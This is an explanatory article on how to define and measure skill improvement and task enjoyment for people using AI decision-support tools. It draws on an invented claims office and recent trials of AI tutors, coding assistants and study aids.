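# Defining and Measuring Skill Improvement and Task Enjoyment in AI-Assisted Work

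## What counts as a human-centric objective

A human-centric objective is an outcome for the person doing the work, such as skill or enjoyment, that a designer sets out to improve. AI decision-support tools help people make judgements, such as which treatment suits a patient or whether an insurer should pay a claim, typically by showing a recommendation with a short explanation. Developers usually judge these tools by the accuracy of the decisions people reach with them, and the companies that sell them also track how often people return. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) count skill, autonomy, collaboration and enjoyment of the task as human-centric objectives. They criticize designers of AI support for focusing almost entirely on accuracy.

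### An invented claims office

A hypothetical insurance office has 300 claims assessors, split into three groups of 100. For 12 weeks, the first group works without AI. The second can ask the AI for an answer, which comes with an explanation. The third can ask only for the explanation and must use it to reach a decision on their own. All the assessors take comparable 20-case tests without AI before and after the 12 weeks.

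| Invented figures | No AI | AI answers plus explanations | AI explanations only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First test, without AI | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy at work | 62% | 84% | 78% |
| Later test, without AI | 64% | 58% | 68% |
| Enjoyment of the work, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| AI requests a day, per assessor | 0 | 41 | 23 |

A manager who judges by accuracy, the number of requests, or how much people say they like the work will choose answers. The ranking changes only when the AI is off. Scores on a 20-case test are then highest for explanations (68%) and lowest for answers (58%), a difference of two cases.

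Assisted performance is how well a person does the task while the AI is available, which is 84% for the group with answers. Unassisted skill is how well a person does comparable tasks without the AI, which is 58% for the same group. Skill gain is the change in unassisted skill between the two dates, which is −2 points for this group. That figure understates the loss, because assessors with no AI gained 4 points from 12 weeks of ordinary practice. The skilling effect is unassisted skill after a period of AI use, minus what it would have been had the person never used the AI. It is 58 − 64 = −6 points for answers and 68 − 64 = +4 points for explanations. Both subtractions assume that the three groups would have improved equally without AI, which equal starting scores alone don't guarantee.

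Real trials have produced both this pattern and its opposite. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Students given a plain GPT-4 tutor scored 48% higher than the control group on assisted practice, but 17% lower on a later exam without it. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, however, access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The invented office therefore shows a possible outcome, and the direction of the effect in any real office has to be measured.

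### Objective, definition, measure, reward

People often use "skill" to mean any of four things. The objective is the outcome somebody wants, such as assessors who judge claims well. The definition states what would count as success, such as the share of new claims of ordinary difficulty that an assessor decides correctly with the AI off. The measure is the procedure that produces a number, such as a 20-case test marked against the rulings of senior staff. The reward is the number that a learning system is trained to maximize, which might be the test score or a substitute that is easier to obtain.

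Each step can go wrong, and each needs a different fix. The definition above leaves out whether an assessor can explain a refusal to an angry claimant, and more testing won't fix that. If 15 of the test's 20 claims involve water damage, the office can keep the definition but needs a better test. Even if the test is sound, a system rewarded for test scores may learn to drill assessors on cases that resemble those on the test. Two people who disagree about whether an AI tool "improves skill" may be talking about different steps.

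Krzysztof Gajos, one of the computer scientists behind the exercise-prescription experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, told Harvard's engineering school that "as respectable engineers, we can optimize for human happiness". This is reasonable as a claim about which objectives are possible, but the rewards in those experiments counted correct answers, some given with AI help and some without. Inferring happiness from correct answers requires a theory of what learning does for people and evidence that the theory holds for the workers in question.

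The table below compares accuracy, engagement, skill and enjoyment. Engagement metrics measure how much people use a tool, for example by requests, session length or return visits.

| Outcome | What someone observes | When the result arrives | Who judges it | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Whether a decision made with the AI is right | Soon after the decision, if a right answer exists | An expert, or later events | A good AI raises it whatever the person knows |
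| Engagement | Requests, minutes, return visits | At once | Nobody; software counts | It rises with usefulness, and equally with dependence or confusion |
| Skill | Decisions on comparable cases with the AI removed | At the next test, preferably after a delay | An expert with an answer key | A test that comes too early or repeats familiar cases flatters people |
| Enjoyment | What people report about the work | Whenever someone asks | The person doing the work | Relief at an easier day can pass for interest in the job |

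Engagement differs from the other objectives because hardly anyone wants requests for their own sake. It is a proxy, an easily observed quantity that stands in for the outcome that matters. In the invented office, 41 requests a day might come from assessors who find the answers useful or from assessors who have stopped reading the claims. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which calls for a well-being mode in language models, argues that developers train on such proxies because they are plentiful, while the outcomes that matter arrive late and are hard to observe at scale. The paper is about emotional support and life advice, where long-run benefit is even harder to determine than at work, but the same pressure applies to a claims office. Requests come in all day, while measuring unassisted skill requires somebody to write and mark a test.

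### Performance and learning

Psychologists knew long before AI assistants that doing well during practice is a poor guide to what people retain. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines performance as temporary fluctuations in behaviour or knowledge, measurable during or immediately after practice. It defines learning as the relatively permanent changes that support retention (keeping a skill over time) and transfer (applying it to new kinds of case).

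Performance during practice and lasting skill can move in opposite directions. Soderstrom and Bjork describe an experiment by Shea and Morgan in which people practised three arm movements for 18 trials each. Some finished all the trials of one movement before starting the next, and others practised the three in random order. Those who practised one movement at a time moved faster throughout practice, but the random-order group did better overall ten minutes later and ten days later. The random-order group also did better on a movement that nobody had practised. Rohrer and Taylor found the same reversal with mathematics. Participants who practised volume problems one shape at a time solved more during practice but fewer a week later than participants who practised the shapes in a mixed order.

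Baddeley and Longman studied how British postal workers should learn to type the new postcodes. Workers who practised for many hours a day reached any given level of typing in fewer days, but those who spread their practice out retained the skill better. A manager who counted only days to competence would have picked the intensive course.

Learning can also occur while performance doesn't improve. In a 1930 experiment, Tolman and Honzik let rats wander a maze without food for ten days, and the rats made many errors. When the researchers added food on day 11, the rats' errors fell almost at once to the level of rats that had found food there from the start, because they had been learning the maze all along.

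In the invented office, then, 78% accuracy at work is not evidence that the group with explanations learned either less or more than the group with 84%. The classic experiments used movements, word lists, typing and textbook problems, which are all quite different from judging a disputed insurance claim. The trials in Fan's review are closer to AI-assisted work, but their results conflict.

*Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice* (Bjork and Bjork, 2020) offers an explanation for why spacing out practice makes people perform worse in the moment but better later. In this account, an item in memory has two strengths. Storage strength is how well a person has learned the item, meaning how richly it connects with related knowledge. Retrieval strength is how easily the item comes to mind right now. Studying or recalling the item raises both, but storage strength rises less when retrieval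 strength is already high. Spacing gives people time to forget a little, which lowers retrieval strength, so the next recall adds more to storage strength.

A desirable difficulty is an obstacle that triggers the mental work that produces learning. Fan concludes that if the effort of recalling, checking and correcting is part of how people build skill, an AI assistant that takes over that effort also takes away the chance to learn. Buçinca and colleagues included explanations without recommendations among their kinds of help for a similar reason, since the person still has to use the explanation to reach a decision.

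Bjork and Bjork insist that only some difficulties are desirable. An obstacle helps only if the learner has the background to overcome it, so the right level of difficulty depends on what that person already knows. An experienced assessor may learn from an explanation that gives no verdict, while a recruit in the first week may not know how to use it and would probably learn more from a worked answer. Bjork and Bjork also report a puzzle they don't resolve. Studies of motor skills have found that people learn better when they feel they are succeeding, which seems to conflict with the finding that useful difficulties feel like failure.

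The Bjorks also report that people tend to prefer the conditions that are worse for learning. Learners take their current performance as a sign of how much they are learning, so smooth practice feels productive. The Bjorks once thought that showing people the benefits of difficulty would change their habits, but they now call that view somewhat naive. This is a good reason not to use a satisfaction score as a stand-in for skill. In the invented office, the assessors with the highest enjoyment score, 3.9 out of 5, were the ones whose skill fell.

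### Motivation and enjoyment

Enjoyment is still an objective in its own right. Research on work usually studies it through self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from studies of motivation. *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective* (Ryan and Deci, 2020) describes the theory's three basic psychological needs, which are autonomy (a sense of initiative and ownership in one's actions), competence (a feeling of mastery), and relatedness (a sense of belonging and connection). The theory predicts better motivation and greater well-being when a workplace or school supports these needs.

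Intrinsic motivation is wanting to do a task for its own sake, and enjoyment is one of its measured components. Ryan and Deci distinguish it from finding a task worthwhile. An assessor may take no pleasure in reading flood reports but still work hard at them because flooded families need their money. Self-determination theory calls this identified regulation. *Self-determination theory in the workplace* (Gagné, Olafsen and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which intrinsic motivation explained more of the variation in almost every work outcome than any other kind of motivation did. The exception was performance, which identified regulation explained better. Making a task enjoyable may therefore raise output less than helping workers see it as worthwhile, so enjoyment is easier to defend as a benefit to the worker.

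Buçinca and colleagues use the need for competence to argue that AI tools should build skill. But competence in the theory is a feeling, which can differ from skill as measured by a test without AI. Buçinca and colleagues themselves cite evidence that recommendations with explanations can leave workers wrongly confident about doing similar tasks in future. An assessor with a good AI might feel more capable each week while getting worse, and a questionnaire about competence would then record an improvement. Anyone who wants to improve both skill and the feeling of competence therefore has to measure them separately.

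The most suggestive evidence on autonomy comes from classrooms. In a study by Reeve and Jang that Ryan and Deci describe, students reported less autonomous motivation when teachers told them answers, and more when teachers offered hints to students who were stuck. These are correlations, and a pupil who is given an answer without asking is in a different position from an adult who asks for one. Relatedness gets less attention, but using an AI may reduce it. Buçinca and colleagues note that workers gain skill when they help one another with hard decisions, and they imagine an assistant that sometimes refers a person to an experienced colleague.

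*Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues, 2025), a synthesis of a research workshop, treats how AI use changes intrinsic motivation as an open question. One contributor, Langer, argued that people need to keep acquiring and evaluating knowledge themselves to stay motivated, and that heavy dependence on AI threatens all three needs. The synthesis also notes that people enjoy different parts of a job. Some like shaping the material directly, and others like sifting through it for something valuable. An AI that produces the material would spoil the work for the first group but might improve it for the second, and an average enjoyment score can hide both effects.

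### Pleasure and flourishing

Whether 3.9 out of 5 is a good result depends partly on what well-being is. *On happiness and human potentials* (2001), a review of the psychological research, distinguishes two views. The hedonic view defines well-being as pleasure and the avoidance of pain. The eudaimonic view, named after Aristotle's word for flourishing, defines it as the degree to which a person is fully functioning. Martela and Sheldon (2019) report the argument that researchers should record whether people are "doing well" as well as whether they are "feeling good". In *Living well*, Ryan, Huta and Deci (2008) go further and define flourishing less by any outcome than by the process of living well. A single end-of-term test would then be an incomplete measure of flourishing.

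Anderson and colleagues give the example of an athlete who feels discomfort during training but is proud of the result. An assessor who struggles with explanations for 12 weeks might be in the same position. On the hedonic view, the invented office should give people answers unless losing skill makes them miserable later. The eudaimonic view favours explanations, though not for everyone. An assessor who plans to retire in the spring and paints in the evenings may flourish without getting better at claims. Skill is one part of functioning well, and its importance depends on the person's aims.

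### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Buçinca and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its actions, to build any of these objectives into a system. The state is the information the system uses to choose an action, such as the type of claim, the AI's confidence and the assessor's record on similar claims. The action is the help it gives, which can be nothing, an explanation, or an answer with an explanation. The reward is the number that follows, for instance 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. A policy is a rule that chooses which kind of help to give in each state. Actions can also change later states, since an assessor who learns something today may handle later claims differently. Training looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward, *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is a number between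 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come. In the invented office, a correct decision is rewarded at once, but a test after 12 weeks is 60 working days away. With γ at 0.99 per day, a point on that test is worth about 0.55 of a point today. At 0.95 it is worth less than 0.05, so a system trained that way would give answers and almost ignore the test.

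## Testing whether people gained skill

An office that wants its AI assistant to build skill needs a way to test skill, and the test's design affects the result. It must choose which skill to test, whom to compare, when to test, how far the test cases differ from the practised ones, and how many cases to set. Five recent experiments made these choices differently. In four of them, at least some people who had used AI did worse when they later worked without it, while in the fifth they did better.

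### Which skill to test

An assessor who works with a good AI may still have to decide claims alone when the system is down and notice when the AI is wrong. These abilities need separate tests. The office tests solo decisions by giving assessors claims with no recommendation. It tests error-catching by attaching a recommendation to every claim, making some recommendations wrong, and counting how many of the wrong ones each assessor rejects. It also has to count rejections of correct recommendations, because an assessor who rejects everything will catch every error. If 5 of 20 recommendations are wrong, the error-catching score is based on only five cases.

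Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested the skills people need to supervise AI-written code. They recruited 52 software developers who used Python regularly but didn't know Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes for two small programming tasks with Trio. Half of them had a chat assistant that could read their code and write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions covered finding bugs, reading code and understanding the library's concepts. Shen and Tamkin left out code-writing questions because syntax errors are easy to fix with an AI query or a web search.

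Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives average quiz scores of 50% for developers with AI and 67% for those without, although its chart shows about 65% for the second group. The gap was largest on the debugging questions. Developers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks, and Shen and Tamkin attribute these developers' better scores to practice fixing them. A quiz on writing Trio code from memory might have produced a different gap, so the result applies to understanding a new library, not to general programming ability.

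### Which comparison group

In the invented office, the skilling effects were −6 points for answers and +4 for explanations. If the office had tested only the two AI groups, it would have seen raw changes of −2 and +8, and so reported a third of the harm from answers and twice the benefit from explanations.

A comparison group also corrects for a difference in difficulty between the two tests. If the later test were 3 points harder than the first, all three groups would score 3 points lower. The raw change for the answers group would become −5, but the skilling effect would still be −6.

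The size of the practice effect can be startling. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had 124 people solve logic puzzles, each of which asked them to put six objects in order from five clues. Participants worked alone at first, then spent 20 minutes in one of three conditions, then worked alone again. Some had no help in the middle phase. Others could click a button that revealed the correct place of one object, at a cost of either 0.1 or 0.18 points from a score that determined their bonus. (The "AI" was a simulation that was always right.)

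People with cheap help placed 1.32 more correct objects per minute at the end than at the start, while people with no help gained 1.95. The skilling effect of cheap help on this measure was therefore about −0.6 objects per minute, although the first group's gain alone would have suggested that the help taught them well. The evidence for this negative effect is weak, since the difference was significant only in a one-sided test at the 10% level.

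The choice of comparison matters even more when a trial includes two kinds of AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested a plain GPT-4 tutor and a guarded version of the same model. The plain tutor raised students' practice scores but lowered their later exam scores. According to Fan, the guarded tutor gave hints instead of solutions. Students who used it did 127% better than the control group on practice problems and showed no detectable deficit on the later exam. The guarded tutor looks successful when compared with the plain one, but the comparison with the control group shows a large improvement in practice and no demonstrated gain in skill.

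The skilling effect is also relative to what people would have done without AI. In the puzzle experiment, people without AI had no help at all. In a real office, assessors without AI can ask a colleague or look up an old ruling.

### Keeping the groups comparable

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but researchers can undo this by excluding some participants' results. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the solution by typing "answer?" The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of them and the control group solved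 74%.

However, Liu and colleagues had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems or failed an attention check. These exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. A person who couldn't do fractions could reach three correct answers by copying from GPT-5, so the AI group probably kept more weak participants.

Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and ran a larger version with 667 people. Everyone solved three easy problems before the AI appeared, and the researchers used those scores to decide whom to exclude. The exclusion rates were nearly equal, at 11.7% with AI and 12.9% without. The gap on the final problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%). The larger version also gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions they had already seen, which disappeared when the AI did. The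 smaller gap may be partly due to this change, or to chance, as well as to the better exclusion rule. An office can avoid the exclusion problem by fixing its list of assessors before anyone gets the AI and then testing everyone on the list, including people who hardly used the AI.

### Four effects of repeated use

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects that separate the help an AI gives today from the consequences of having used it before. The paper's notation lists a person's full history of assistance, which this section shortens to *Y*(past, now). *Y* is average accuracy at some date *t*, and each position is 1 if people had AI and 0 if they didn't. For example, *Y*(1, 0) is the average accuracy of people who had AI for every earlier decision but don't have it for this one.

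The table shows the effects for the answers group at the end of the 12 weeks, assuming that the group's 84% accuracy at work would also hold on the test cases. It also uses a new invented figure, a score of 80% with the AI for assessors who first get it on the day of the test.

| Effect | Definition | In words | Invented office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global, τ | *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 0) | AI all along, compared with never | 84 − 64 = +20 |
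| Immediate, δ | *Y*(0, 1) − *Y*(0, 0) | AI for the first time today, compared with never | 80 − 64 = +16 |
| Habituation, Δ | *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 1) | AI all along, compared with the first time today | 84 − 80 = +4 |
| Skilling, λ | *Y*(1, 0) − *Y*(0, 0) | AI until today and then removed, compared with never | 58 − 64 = −6 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects (16 + 4 = 20). It doesn't include the skilling effect, so an office can measure a global effect of +20 without learning that its assessors have become worse at deciding without the AI. Habituation and skilling can have opposite signs, as they do here. Assessors who come to trust an AI that is usually right will make better decisions with it, even if they are forgetting how to decide alone.

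The signs of the two effects can also help identify what to fix. If the AI hurts at first but habituation is positive, people need time to learn the tool, and Wang and Baiocchi recommend training them before they use it for real decisions. If the AI helps at first but habituation is negative, people may have started to accept everything it recommends, or to ignore it. The effects alone can't show which explanation is right, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews.

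Few researchers look for any of this. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithm-assisted decisions from 2023 to mid-2026, and only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes under repeated exposure. They used an AI tool, Elicit, to find and screen the papers and extract the data. One of them then checked the extracted data by hand and corrected 36 entries on this question. The count of 51 is therefore approximate, and Elicit may have screened out relevant trials, but such errors can't explain why so few trials dealt with the question.

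### Staggered starts and stops

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design to estimate all four effects over time. Researchers randomly assign people to have the AI throughout, never have it, start without it and gain it on a random date, or start with it and lose it on a random date. An ordinary stepped wedge trial, which is common in medicine, staggers only the start dates.

Suppose the claims office ran this design with weekly dates. In week 6, it would compare four sets of assessors.

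- Those losing the AI that week, compared with those who haven't yet had it, give the skilling effect after five weeks of use.
- Those gaining the AI that week, compared with those who haven't yet had it, give the immediate effect.
- Those who have had the AI since week 1 and still have it, compared with those gaining it that week, give the habituation effect.
- Those who have had the AI since week 1 and still have it, compared with those who haven't yet had it, give the global effect.

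Repeating the comparisons each week would show when a loss of skill begins and whether it grows. The same person can be used in more than one comparison. For example, an assessor who is due to get the AI in week 9 counts as having no AI until then.

The design needs a lot of people. Twelve weekly dates require at least 24 schedules, so an even split of 300 assessors puts 12 or 13 on each. The skilling effect at week 12 would be estimated by comparing about a dozen assessors who had just lost the AI with about a dozen who never had it. With a 20-case test and the assumptions about precision set out below, the 95% margin would be about 12 points either way, twice the effect the office is looking for. Wang and Baiocchi derive a better split than an even one, but some loss of precision is unavoidable. An office that cares only about skill at week 12 should keep its groups whole and test everyone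 without AI at the end, which gives the skilling effect for that one date.

A tempting alternative is to toss a coin for every claim and show the AI's recommendation on half of them. Fifty-two of the 274 trials randomised individual decisions in this way. Each assessor then has a mixed history, and the office can't estimate the skilling effect without strong assumptions about how past exposure carries over. Even the global effect can come out wrong. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people agree with the algorithm more the more they have used it. In a long trial, the coin-toss estimate then falls short of the true global effect by

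(1 − *p*)(2μ − 1)β

where *p* is the share of decisions with help, μ is the algorithm's accuracy, and β is how much constant past use raises the chance that a person agrees with it. With *p* = 0.5, μ = 0.85 and β = 0.2, the estimate is 7 points too low.

Staggered schedules remove this bias but add noise. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of the same model, the staggered design estimated the average global effect more accurately when the study had more than about 175 people if β was 0.2, or about 3,678 people if β was 0.05.

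The definitions rest on assumptions that could easily fail in an office. Wang and Baiocchi assume that one person's AI doesn't affect another person's decisions. If assessors tell colleagues in the no-AI group what the AI taught them, that group learns too and the measured skilling effect shrinks. Assigning whole branches to a schedule would help, but it requires many branches. Wang and Baiocchi also restrict their framework to algorithms that stay the same throughout and give a single recommendation. Chat assistants produce long answers that depend on the question, and they may adapt to the user. The four comparisons still make sense for such systems, but the AI may have changed by the time people lose access to it in week 12.

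### When to test

Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz within minutes of the programming tasks, and Liu and colleagues began their test as soon as they removed the AI, so neither experiment can show whether the difference would have lasted until the next day. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested 211 undergraduates twice. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words on the topic. Students in half of the computer labs could use any generative AI and had a ChatGPT account open on their screens, while the rest could use only traditional resources. Every student answered five multiple-choice questions straight afterwards and came back about a week later for another test and a new essay, all without help.

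Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 6.7 points higher on the immediate test than the control group, which averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, so about three-quarters of the gain had lasted. While students had the AI, the quality of their essays barely differed from the control group's. A week later, writing unaided, they wrote essays that were clearer and more relevant to the question than the control group's. Testing only in the first session would have missed this difference. Students with AI access also broke the rules more often on the immediate test, but Contractor and Reyes calculate that this explains at most a modest share of the gain.

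People who use AI don't always do better on delayed tests. Fan describes a trial by Barcaui in which 120 people studied with or without an unrestricted chatbot. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower.

Testing people right after the AI is removed can also mix skill with willingness to try. In Liu and colleagues' first experiment, the AI group skipped 20% of the final problems and the control group skipped 11%. Among the problems people attempted, the AI group solved about 71% and the control group about 83%. This 12-point gap is smaller than the 17-point gap when skipped problems count as unsolved, but it doesn't isolate skill either, because people presumably skipped the problems they found hardest. Liu and colleagues treat the skipping as a separate finding, a loss of persistence. But they had told participants that there was no penalty for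 wrong answers and that pay didn't depend on the score. Wu and colleagues paid 18 cents for each puzzle solved in the final phase, which gave people a reason to try.

The invented office could test assessors on the day the AI is turned off and again a month later. If assessors go back to using the AI between the tests, the second result reflects another month of AI use as well as retention. If they keep working without it, the practice may restore a lost skill. Either arrangement is reasonable if the office applies it to all the groups and reports which one it used.

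### How far the test should differ from practice

The office needs two sets of 20 claims so that assessors aren't retested on cases they have already seen. Half of each group should take one set first, and half the other. The office also has to decide how different the later claims should be from those used in practice. New water-damage claims would test whether assessors can apply what they practised, while claims under a policy that the office started selling last week would test whether their skill transfers to a different kind of claim.

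The five experiments mostly tested people on material close to what they had practised. Liu and colleagues gave people more fraction problems after fraction practice, and more reading questions after reading practice. Contractor and Reyes set new questions and a new essay title on the same topic. Shen and Tamkin's test differed a little more from the practice, since developers practised by writing programs and then answered questions about code.

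Wu and colleagues' puzzles show how people can improve at a test without improving at the skill it is supposed to measure. Some objects carried visual marks that recurred from puzzle to puzzle and tended to go with particular positions. A participant who spotted the pattern could place those objects without reasoning from the clues. Participants could therefore have become faster by learning the marks, getting better at logic, or both. A final set of puzzles without the marks would have separated these two effects. Similarly, an insurance assessor might learn that most claims from one repair firm are inflated. Knowing this would help the assessor score well, but only until the firm closed.

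The choice of score can also change the conclusion. In the last phase of the puzzle experiment, accuracy was about the same whether people had previously had cheap help, expensive help or none, so someone who measured only accuracy would conclude that help had no lasting effect. But people who had had cheap help took longer, at about 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92 for those who had had none. An extra 20 seconds might not matter in a claims office but could in an emergency ward.

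### How many cases to use

A short test is cheap, but luck has a large influence on each score. Suppose that assessors' true abilities have a standard deviation of 10 points and that they get about 60% of cases right. The 95% margin on the difference between two groups is then roughly

1.96 × √[(2/*N*) × (*s*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)]

where *N* is the number of people in each group (100), *s* is the spread in ability (0.10), *p* is the share correct (0.6) and *n* is the number of test cases. The term *s*² reflects who happened to land in each group, and more cases can't reduce it. The term *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* reflects luck on individual cases and shrinks as the test gets longer.

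| Test cases per person | 95% margin, points | Range for the −6 effect of answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 8.3 | −14.3 to +2.3 |
| 6 | 6.2 | −12.2 to +0.2 |
| 20 | 4.1 | −10.1 to −1.9 |
| 40 | 3.5 | −9.5 to −2.5 |
| Unlimited | 2.8 | −8.8 to −3.2 |

The office can conclude that answers reduced skill if the test has 20 cases. With six cases, the estimate is still −6 but is too imprecise to rule out zero effect. A six-case test would need about 227 assessors in each group to match the precision of the 20-case test. Going from 20 cases to 40 adds little precision, because the differences between assessors remain.

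Even with 20 cases, the +4 effect of explanations has a range of −0.1 to +8.1, so the office hasn't quite shown that explanations build skill. If assessors' true abilities stay in roughly the same order over the 12 weeks, statistically adjusting each later score for the score on the first test cuts the margin from about 4.1 points to about 3.7, just enough to exclude zero. Simply subtracting the first score would widen the margin to about 4.3, because it adds the luck of the first test to the luck of the second.

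Liu and colleagues' larger fractions experiment resembles this example. They also found a gap of 6 points, using only three test problems. The effect was −0.20 standard deviations, and even with 585 people in the analysis, the 95% interval (−0.36 to −0.03) only narrowly excluded zero. Shen and Tamkin used a longer test but had only 26 people in each group. They found a loss of 0.74 standard deviations, and a rough calculation from the group sizes gives an interval from 0.2 to 1.3. This is good evidence of a loss, but its size could be anywhere from modest to very large.

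Adding cases helps only if the cases are good. Shen and Tamkin tried five versions of their quiz before the main experiment. They checked that each question correlated with the total score, that none was far too easy or too hard, and that no question revealed the answer to another. The office's formula treats each assessor's cases as a new random sample of all claims. If everyone takes the same 20 cases, a result may depend on peculiarities of those cases.

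### Assigned help and actual use

Fan distinguishes the kind of help a designer assigns (the assigned condition) from the parts of the thinking a person actually does (the realised allocation of work). These can differ. In the invented office, an assessor in the answers group might decide every claim before looking at the AI's answer, and an assessor in the explanations group might skim the explanation and guess. Random assignment therefore supports causal conclusions about the help people were offered, but not about how they chose to use it.

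The larger fractions experiment shows how easy it is to confuse the two. Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used the assistant, then compared their scores on the final problems.

| Group | Share of the AI group | Final problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mainly asked for answers | 61% | 65% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Reported no AI use | 12% | 89% |
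| Control group, no AI available | – | 77% |

These scores don't establish that hints protect skill and answers destroy it. People who had the AI and ignored it did 12 points better than people who never had it, and the AI can't have taught them anything they didn't ask it. A likelier explanation is that people who were already good at fractions, or who wanted the practice, left the AI alone. If so, some of the low scores among people who asked for answers reflect differences that existed before they asked. Liu and colleagues point out that the groups didn't differ significantly on the first three problems, which is some reassurance, but those problems were easy, and easy problems are bad at separating strong people from average ones. Liu and colleagues also caution that these comparisons aren't necessarily causal.

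Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the developers with AI and grouped them by how they had used it. Four who had the assistant write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, and four who repeatedly asked it to fix their bugs averaged 24%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%, close to the developers without AI. Two who had the AI write code and then questioned it until they understood the code scored highest, at 86%. These results offer useful ideas for new versions of an assistant, but the groups were small and the developers chose their own approaches, so the results show little about what would happen if an employer required one approach.

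Contractor and Reyes found that only about 68% of students who were allowed AI used it. The 6.7-point gain they report is therefore the effect of access, averaged over users and non-users. If access made no difference to students who didn't use the AI, the average effect on those who did was about 6.7 ÷ 0.68, or 9.9 points. A college deciding whether to allow AI needs the effect of access, while a student deciding whether to use it is more interested in the effect on users. Comparing users with non-users directly, or dropping the non-users from the AI group, would be the wrong way to estimate the effect on users.

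Wu and colleagues came closest to influencing actual use without dictating it, by randomly assigning the price of help. People made 6.67 requests on average when help was cheap and 3.33 when it was expensive, but that difference was uncertain, and 33 of the 82 people with access never asked for help. People who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking tended to gain more skill, while the number of requests had no clear relation to gains. This suggests that an office should pay more attention to when assessors ask for help than to how often. But people chose how long to think before asking, so Wu and colleagues describe the link as an association.

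To test whether hints are better than answers, an experimenter has to assign people to receive one or the other, as Bastani and colleagues did with their two tutors. To test whether thinking first helps, an experimenter could make the assistant wait a minute before it responds for a random half of the users. In both cases, the main result should compare everyone assigned to one group with everyone assigned to the other. Records of actual use can help explain that result.

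### Why the results differ

| Experiment | People analysed | Help assigned | Test without AI | Result, compared with no AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bastani and colleagues | About 1,000 | GPT-4 tutor, plain or hints only | Later mathematics exam | Plain: 17% lower. Hints: no detectable deficit |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | Coding assistant | 14-question quiz, minutes later | 17 points lower |
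| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | Any generative AI | Knowledge tests, at once and a week later | 6.7 points higher, then 5.1 |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,058 | GPT-5 loaded with solutions | Three problems, at once | 17, 6 and 13 points lower in three experiments |
| Wu and colleagues | 124 | Simulated AI that reveals part of the solution | More puzzles, after a short break | Similar accuracy, slower after cheap help |

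The most plausible explanation for the disagreement is that the AI took over different parts of the work. In the fractions experiments, it could do exactly what the test later required. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, it could draft the essay, but the test asked about facts and concepts. Students with AI access spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching, so the AI seems to have freed time for the part of the work that the test measured. Students who used the AI mainly to explain things kept their test gains a week later. Those who had it write for them produced somewhat better essays at first, but lost that advantage when they no longer had the AI.

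A trial by Kumar and colleagues, which Fan also reviews, fits the same explanation. Its 968 participants practised empathic communication themselves while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. But leaving more of the work to the person isn't always better. In a trial by Alsaiari and colleagues, which Fan also cites, students who received direct feedback had about three times the odds of revising their work as students who received only prompts to reflect.

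Instructions may also matter. Shen and Tamkin encouraged developers to work as fast as possible, which gave them a reason to let the AI write the code. Contractor and Reyes told students to study as they would for a college assignment and tied their pay to how well they did. A claims office with a daily quota is more like Shen and Tamkin's study, and one running a training month is more like Contractor and Reyes's. No one has randomised both the instructions and the kind of help in one study, so we can only guess how much of the disagreement each explains.

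These experiments were also short compared with office use. Participants in Liu and colleagues' experiments had access to AI for part of a session of about 15 minutes, and those in Contractor and Reyes' had it for at most 35 minutes. Over 12 weeks of daily use, small losses could add up, or they could fade as people learn when to rely on the AI. The averages may also hide opposite effects on different people. Contractor and Reyes found that gains tended to be larger among students with better grades and test scores, so an office's average could rise even if its weakest assessors didn't improve.

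## Asking people whether they enjoyed the work

In the invented claims office, assessors' enjoyment of the work ranged from 3.5 out of 5 without AI to 3.9 with AI answers. The meaning of those scores depends on what the office asked and when. They can't be checked against an answer key, as skill test results can, because only the assessors know whether they found the work interesting.

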